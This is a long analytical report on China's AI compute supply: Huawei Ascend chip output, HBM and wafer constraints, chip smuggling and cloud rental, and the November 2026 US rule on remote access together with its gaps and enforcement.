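Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the company would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep a chip's processor busy. Chinese factories should make much more HBM by 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors will limit its compute production almost as much as the memory shortage.

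Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The average Huawei chip is as fast as 0.59 H100s and the average Nvidia chip is as fast as 3.9, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

Other figures are broadly consistent with this. Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascend chips in the first half of the year, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach about 1.5 million. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei's share in 2026 would be under 3% if it made 1 million chips and about 4% if it made 2 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute Chinese companies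 produce, which would put China's total output at about 1.1 million H100e.

### Processor wafers

Chip factories print circuits on silicon wafers and cut the wafers into pieces called dies. An Ascend chip contains two large processor dies. SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces them with a 7-nanometre-class process, roughly the technology of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine details in several passes on older ones, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

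Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−D · A)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work, which implies that only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its new Ascend 950. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though the 950 is slower than the 910C on paper.

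At a 35% yield, a standard wafer provides about 50 working Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million of these chips in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Estimates of China's leading-edge capacity range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Huawei's phone processors probably use more than twice as many wafers as its AI chips, so if wafers were the only constraint, Huawei could make more AI chips by making fewer phone processors.

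Wafers are scarcer for other Chinese chip designers. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. China wants to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within a year or two. But SMIC's co-chief executive said in early 2026 that some machines the company had bought might stand idle that year because the supporting equipment had not arrived.

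### High-bandwidth memory

The United States banned HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could build in 2026 from each source of memory. The last column applies Epoch AI's conversion rates to each row.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
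| Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E, but that only 20% to 30% of what it made was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. If Huawei gets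 no Chinese HBM in 2026, its output falls to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output would fall relative to Nvidia's even if CXMT more than tripled the wafers it uses for HBM between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The next table compares the two companies under the assumption that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

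| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. China closes most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's faster processors get more and more compute out of each gigabyte.

The 1% figure leaves out slower memory, which Chinese factories could also supply and which half of Huawei's chips use in 2026. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips with slower memory in 2028, each twice as fast as today's, its share would still be under 2%. Epoch AI also estimated that smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's share to about 11%.

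China could make many more AI chips by the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, at least twice as much computing power as all of China has now. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

### Packaging and Huawei's faster schedule

The next step, packaging, joins the processor dies and the memory into one chip. China has large packaging companies and can still buy many of the machines it needs. But packaging will become harder, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. A package with more parts is more likely to have a defect, and Huawei loses more when it does.

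Huawei's long-term answer is to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already does this in phone chips but doesn't plan to do it in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, because stacks of large dies are much less likely to work. A stack needs at least two working dies. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all stacks would work with phone-sized dies, but only about 1% would work with the largest AI dies. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, using a much denser process.

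Huawei announced in September that it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Infobae, *Huawei adelanta tres trimestres el lanzamiento de su chip Ascend 960DT*, 2026). Epoch AI had calculated from the old schedule that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The earlier release would reduce that ratio to about 9.

When memory is scarce, a faster chip adds little total compute if it also needs more memory. Huawei's figures for a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips imply that each has about twice the speed of a 950DT and up to 1.7 times the memory. Using the same supply of memory for 960s instead of 950DTs would therefore yield only about 15% more compute. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

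### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. In both systems, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, but Huawei can't maintain full speed among so many. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to arrange the work to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

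Huawei may have difficulty building even larger systems. In 2025 it announced that the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have 15,488 chips, but in September 2026 it described one with 4,096. The company also says it can connect SuperPoDs into clusters of up to a million chips. A cluster of that size would use two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

Using more chips takes more power. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts. If they are 910Cs, that is roughly 550 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 900 for OpenAI. The newer 950DT is much more efficient at running trained models, and Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300.

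Larger clusters also have more breakdowns. If each chip fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 12,500 chips has about 11 failures a day, and a cluster of 50,000 has about 46. In a large training run, one failed machine can hold up thousands of others while engineers restart the run from the last saved copy. Ryan Cunningham assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress only 40% to 75% of the time.

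Huawei's Horinger data centre grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100 chips (H100e) in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028. It follows construction through satellite images, using signs such as spinning fans on the cooling towers to tell when a building starts operating. The site's servers have 170 megawatts of power, which works out to about 480 H100e per megawatt, or 280 if we count all the power the site can draw.

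Horinger is weaker evidence of what China can make by itself. Epoch AI believes Horinger uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

### Training models on Chinese chips

Huawei's CANN software has been a serious obstacle to training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Since then, other Chinese developers have reported training models successfully on Ascend.

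The best-documented case is LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever having to return to an earlier saved version. Ryan Cunningham checked whether this was plausible:

1. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 35 trillion tokens require about 10²⁵ operations.
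2. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and points to something like the Ascend 910B.
3. If such chips reach 30% of their rated speed and lose some time to failures, the run takes about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips.

He concludes that the claim is technically feasible. But LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

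Z.ai, which the US government barred from buying Nvidia chips in January 2025, has gone further in giving up American hardware. It reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips. In July 2026 it finished a data centre designed to draw about a gigawatt and use only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* reports that it had installed at least 10,000 chips there. If they use as much power as chips in CloudMatrix systems, 10,000 chips need only about 14 megawatts, so the building may have been almost empty, which suggests that China can build data centres faster than it can supply chips for them.

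A month later, Z.ai said it was serving its GLM-5.3-Flash model from more than 100,000 Chinese chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. If those chips are about as fast as the Ascend 910B, they add up to roughly 38,000 H100e. Z.ai would not confirm who made them.

These results partly support Jensen Huang's argument that China can simply link many weaker chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk compared two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with 7 million mostly weak ones. It concluded that the second country could not train the next generation of frontier models, because weak chips lose too much time moving data. LongCat shows that a very large training run on weak chips is possible, but it remains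 uncertain whether such chips can train a frontier model.

China might have enough Huawei Ascend 950DT chips for a few frontier projects. Ryan Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, although failures and low efficiency could stretch this to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, used for much of a year, could support the whole project, including experiments and post-training. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for three to six such projects if the chips were used for nothing else. But DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 at a new data centre to run its models.

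### Which research work suits these chips

Automated researchers spend most of their time generating text and code. This work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which is where Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's. Ryan Cunningham estimates that three to five Huawei Ascend chips can do as much of this work as one of Nvidia's best chips. Training a frontier model depends more on arithmetic and on constant communication across the whole cluster, and matching the same Nvidia chip at that takes eight to ten.

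DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would therefore be worth about 40,000 GB300s for running AI agents, but only 16,000 to 20,000 for a large training run. Reinforcement learning suits Ascend chips almost as well as running agents does, because it consists mostly of running a model. The chips are also good for testing finished models and producing synthetic training data. A lab can divide all of these tasks into independent jobs, so a broken chip interrupts only one job.

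Small experiments should also work well if each fits inside one CloudMatrix system. Chinese chips are poorly suited to pre-training and to experiments at a tenth of full size, which need thousands of chips to work together for weeks. A lab could use Chinese chips for its agents and save its Nvidia chips for these tasks. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs already do something similar. They still train mostly on Nvidia chips but increasingly run the finished models on Chinese ones.

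Huawei's output in 2028, again counting only Chinese HBM, would be 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured in H100e. The larger share helps China most if extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of large experiments.

### Whether export controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei had 28%. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, now says that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter, when customers in China accounted for 91% of its revenue.

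Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips also help to improve Huawei's. They find bugs in CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, and share their fixes, and Huawei learns early what new models will need. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reports that DeepSeek has published software for programming Huawei's Ascend chips and is now helping to design future ones. Epoch AI thinks this cooperation could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest, but says it is at an early stage.

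The objection is strongest against the controls on finished chips, because these send customers to Huawei. Controls on memory and manufacturing equipment limit how many of those customers Huawei can serve. It already can't meet demand in China, and Xu says this is why it has no plans for large-scale exports. More demand would give Huawei more money and experience, but not many more chips in the next few years. CXMT does not seem to need help from the controls to pay for new factories. It made about $20 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, presumably almost all of it from ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide.

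Some Chinese observers consider the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). If they are right, the case for lifting the controls is weaker, because selling China more Nvidia chips would give its labs more compute now without keeping them dependent on Nvidia later. McGuire calculated that China could not make as much compute in a year as 3 million of Nvidia's H200s would provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

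The export controls could hurt the United States in the long run. They reduce China's supply of chips during the 2020s, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to develop every step of production themselves, including the lithography machines they are unlikely to have before 2030. Most of the harm would come in the 2030s, so it matters less if automated research decides which country leads before then.

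## How China gets foreign chips: purchase, smuggling and rental

Chinese labs still train most of their leading models on Nvidia chips. They buy some of these with the US government's permission, get others from smugglers and rent the rest in data centres abroad. The US has changed its rules on buying several times since 2022, but it left renting almost unrestricted until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that by then rented chips supplied a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models.

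### Buying chips with permission

The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, which made its A800 and H800 legal to sell in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials had put too much weight on link speed, since a manufacturer could understate it or leave it adjustable after the sale. Officials had also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

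In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, replaced its limit on link speed with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's processing power divided by its area, so a manufacturer could no longer stay under the limit by splitting a powerful design into several small chips. BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is based outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

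Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied by being slow at arithmetic but kept its fast memory. Washington restricted it in April 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS put the policy into effect in January and now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, a chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the bandwidth limit, at 8,000 gigabytes a second.

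BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes each licence conditional on testing by a laboratory in the United States and checks on the buyer. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American users, and exports must not delay American orders. Buyers must also keep third parties from using the chips remotely without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether the government can enforce these conditions once the chips are in China.

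Chinese buyers received approvals in May 2026, and by November these covered nearly 900,000 AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If most of the chips are H200s, they would give China about as much computing power as everything Huawei expects to make this year.

It is unclear how many H200s have arrived in China. Around June, a reader commenting on an Asia Society analysis said that the ten approved companies had received none and that Beijing had told them to wait, but a reader's comment is weak evidence. Nvidia's 34% share of the Chinese market in the first half of the year suggests that it was still selling some chips there, though they may not have been H200s.

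Saving orders for Huawei is an obvious reason for Beijing to hold buyers back, but Huawei can't fill the orders it already has. While that shortage lasts, the policy leaves Chinese labs without chips that Washington would let them buy, and the United States gets neither the fee nor Chinese dependence on Nvidia.

### Whether to sell

Supporters of chip sales to China want the revenue, and they want Chinese companies to keep using American hardware. They also doubt that restrictions work for long. As Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes their case, Chinese labs have responded by training abroad, linking more chips together and finding more efficient algorithms, all of which the controls were supposed to prevent. Workarounds that succeed will remain even if Washington later changes its controls.

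Opponents reply that Chinese chips are two generations behind and that Chinese labs have to spend time adapting their software to them, which was the aim of the controls. They take projections in Congress that China won't make chips equal to the H200 until 2028 as a sign that the policy is buying time. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better frontier models.

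The Asia Society analysis takes a middle position. It finds that the controls do hinder China, which has not fully got around them at the frontier, but that tightening them further would achieve less because Chinese companies are now so used to adapting.

If compute decides who leads in automated research, the case against selling H200s to China looks stronger for the next few years. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so H200s would add to China's compute and take few orders from Huawei. The case for sales improves once Huawei has chips to spare and can lose customers to Nvidia, but by then those customers will also be harder to win back.

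Chinese companies can also design their own chips and pay foreign factories to make them. US rules presume that an advanced processor is for data centres unless someone shows otherwise, but until November 2026 factories and packaging companies could often clear a Chinese design by certifying it themselves. BIS has now limited this self-certification. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects most of the phone chips to be approved eventually but is unsure about chips for data centres.

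### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total compute. The true number could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

Estimates of chip smuggling have to rely on indirect evidence, such as trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain this gap, because smugglers need to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but have less reason to hide them from Chinese ones. Some of the $3.2 billion gap could also arise because countries classify goods differently and don't always agree on where a shipment came from.

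If each chip cost $20,000 to $40,000, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would pay for 80,000 to 160,000 chips. If those were H100-class chips, they would make up between an eighth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Most smuggled chips would then have come through other countries, or through Malaysia without appearing in either country's records.

Two individual cases each involve a larger sum than the whole Malaysian discrepancy. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The New York Times found that Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, had sent out more than $5 billion worth of US technology. Neither sum measures how many chips ended up in China.

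Hindustan Times reports that China has built several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including some that use Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. People in the industry say these clusters fall far short of what Chinese labs need for training. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips, but his analysis can't show which.

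In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Purchases by companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports listing the chip model, quantity and final destination for each purchase. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and tighter licensing for the whole country among the possible penalties.

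These rules do little about chips that have already been diverted. After the guidance in May, data centres that held chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells.

### How renting became the way around the controls

The 2023 US rules barred exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the rules did not expressly cover a company that keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells a Chinese customer time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

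In May 2026 Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Chinese customers' rental of foreign chips as legal, even in data centres inside the United States. Big cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of that capacity under contracts lasting five to seven years. At least eleven organisations with links to the Chinese state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

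Washington has tried several times to close the gap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed limited restrictions on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. It still warned that training models for Chinese companies could raise suspicions of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would give BIS explicit power over rented computing, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. American Action Forum warned that it would probably also slow AI development in the United States.

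Nobody knows exactly how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low end relies on press reports, and the high end is far above any reported figure. ChinaTalk's November estimate of 1.2 million is near the bottom of the range, and is about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

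Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. From January to October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites that ChinaTalk believes have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e, so more than half of China's rented compute may be less than a year old. Before the new rule, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029.

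### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each.

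"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must therefore ask whether a data centre has Chinese customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. They can't avoid the question by dealing through an intermediary. A data centre's owner also needs a licence to use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, so a Chinese lab can't get around the rule by ordering a finished model from abroad.

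The rule reaches chips that are already in place. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after it buys the hardware, its operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get one. In guidance released on 1 December, BIS set the date at 17 February 2027, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

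A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model, but it is large enough for useful research. It could support about 80 to 350 eight-hour agent shifts a day, based on the earlier estimate from OpenAI's bills. BIS has set the limit low enough to restrict large groups of automated researchers as well as training runs.

### Gaps and legal doubts

According to ChinaTalk, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers abroad. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. Meanwhile, Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are looking for capacity in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. People in the industry consider this risky and doubt that the companies will find large enough clusters.

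Another gap is the exemption for recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. Data centres don't need a licence for chips they use only to rank, filter or suggest content for a commercial service, if they notify BIS. ByteDance, which relies on such systems, is probably the main customer of the company that runs the two largest Johor sites. The same chips can also train a language model, and BIS has not explained how it would detect that. Chris McGuire, who calculated how far behind China's chip production is, fears that a broad reading of the exemption would leave an enormous loophole.

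The threshold may also allow many small rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It seems a company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of many unconnected operators. It would need more than 130 operators to reach 100,000 chips, and it could not use the chips together for one large training run. But AI agents and small experiments don't need to run in one place, so the gap helps automated research more than it helps pre-training.

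The legal basis is open to challenge too. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies on this scale has been illegal since 2023, which surprised the companies doing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity was not subject to the controls, because it sent no hardware, software or technology to the customer. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A data-centre operator could cite both facts in a lawsuit against the agency.

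### What a six-month delay assumes

ChinaTalk calculates that under the rule, Chinese companies will reach a given amount of frontier compute about six months later than they would have without it. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones, because frontier training needs large clusters.

The result depends most on how much of China's rented compute the rule stops, and uncertainty about that share accounts for roughly half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

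The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much the rule legally covers, how much of that BIS licenses, and how much escapes enforcement. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all of the frontier compute that China visibly rents. If the rule covers all rented compute, BIS licenses a quarter of it, and a quarter of the remainder escapes enforcement, then the rule stops 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, which gives a delay of about six months.

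A simple formula offers a check. If China loses a share s of its frontier compute, and its compute grows by a factor of g each year, it gets back to its old level after

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g) years.

Rented chips make up a third of China's frontier compute, so stopping half of the rentals would remove a sixth of that compute. The table uses two growth rates: the 1.9-fold increase that IFP forecasts for China in 2027 and the recent worldwide rate of 2.6-fold. The last column extrapolates linearly from ChinaTalk's figure of one month per 10 points.

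| Share of rented compute the rule stops | Delay if compute grows 1.9-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.6-fold a year | ChinaTalk, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 months | 1.1 months | About 3 months |
| 50% | 3.4 months | 2.3 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 100% | 7.6 months | 5.1 months | 10 to 12 months |

ChinaTalk's estimated delays are longer than the formula's, probably because the formula removes only the compute that China rents today. Without the rule, Chinese companies would have kept renting more, and by 2028 rented chips might have been well over a third of their frontier compute. The six-month estimate therefore depends mostly on a forecast of compute that doesn't exist yet. The rule would delay China less if a power shortage in Malaysia would have limited rentals anyway, or if Chinese factories expand faster than expected.

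A six-month delay in compute should delay Chinese models by less than six months. ChinaTalk notes that followers can learn from leaders, train on their models' outputs or steal the models themselves, but a lab still needs chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 6 to 7 months, so even two or three extra months would be a noticeable change.

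### First effects

Some deals fell through before the rule appeared. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but it pulled out in early November after US officials raised concerns. After the rule came out, bankers began to reconsider financing for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to supply ByteDance with computing power. China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese labs' remote access to foreign chips.

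The clearest early case is Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers providers abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all its overseas computing, it expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed insiders. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about mid-2027. One insider said the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

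Z.ai's delay is harder to attribute to the rule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Existing rental providers also have until February to get licences. So far, the rule has mainly raised the risk of a longer delay. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. It says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

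Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that, of the two American measures, blocking distillation slows post-training and the smaller updates between major releases, while cutting off rented chips slows the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, so losing rented chips should affect it less.

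### Whether Washington will enforce it

BIS will decide on licences case by case, and it has not published the factors it will consider. It expects about a hundred more applications a year. ChinaTalk describes the agency as remarkably slow at processing licences, so some rentals could end in February because BIS has not yet decided. If BIS is more lenient, it could approve most existing contracts and leave the rule with little effect.

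The administration is divided over how strict to be. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department has to enforce the rule, of having stalled a crackdown on chip diversion. Jensen Huang had stepped down from Nvidia during a still-unresolved scandal over diversion and espionage. ChinaTalk reports that Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him a week after the rule came out, and now considers enforcement uncertain.

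Even if Commerce wants to enforce the rule, companies will try to evade it through middlemen. Megaspeed, the company under criminal investigation, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be enough for about 60,000 H100e, roughly 80 times the new threshold. Rhodium Group sees the United States choosing between robust enforcement and making deals with China in which it trades access to chips.

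## Catching up by copying and sharing

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. In the two-rival model, where each side must find every improvement itself, that ratio produces a gap of almost three years. Either Chinese labs get a lot of help from American research, or one of the two measurements is misleading. The explanation matters for automated research because a company whose AI does its research in secret can cut off some kinds of help more easily than others.

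### How far behind Chinese models are

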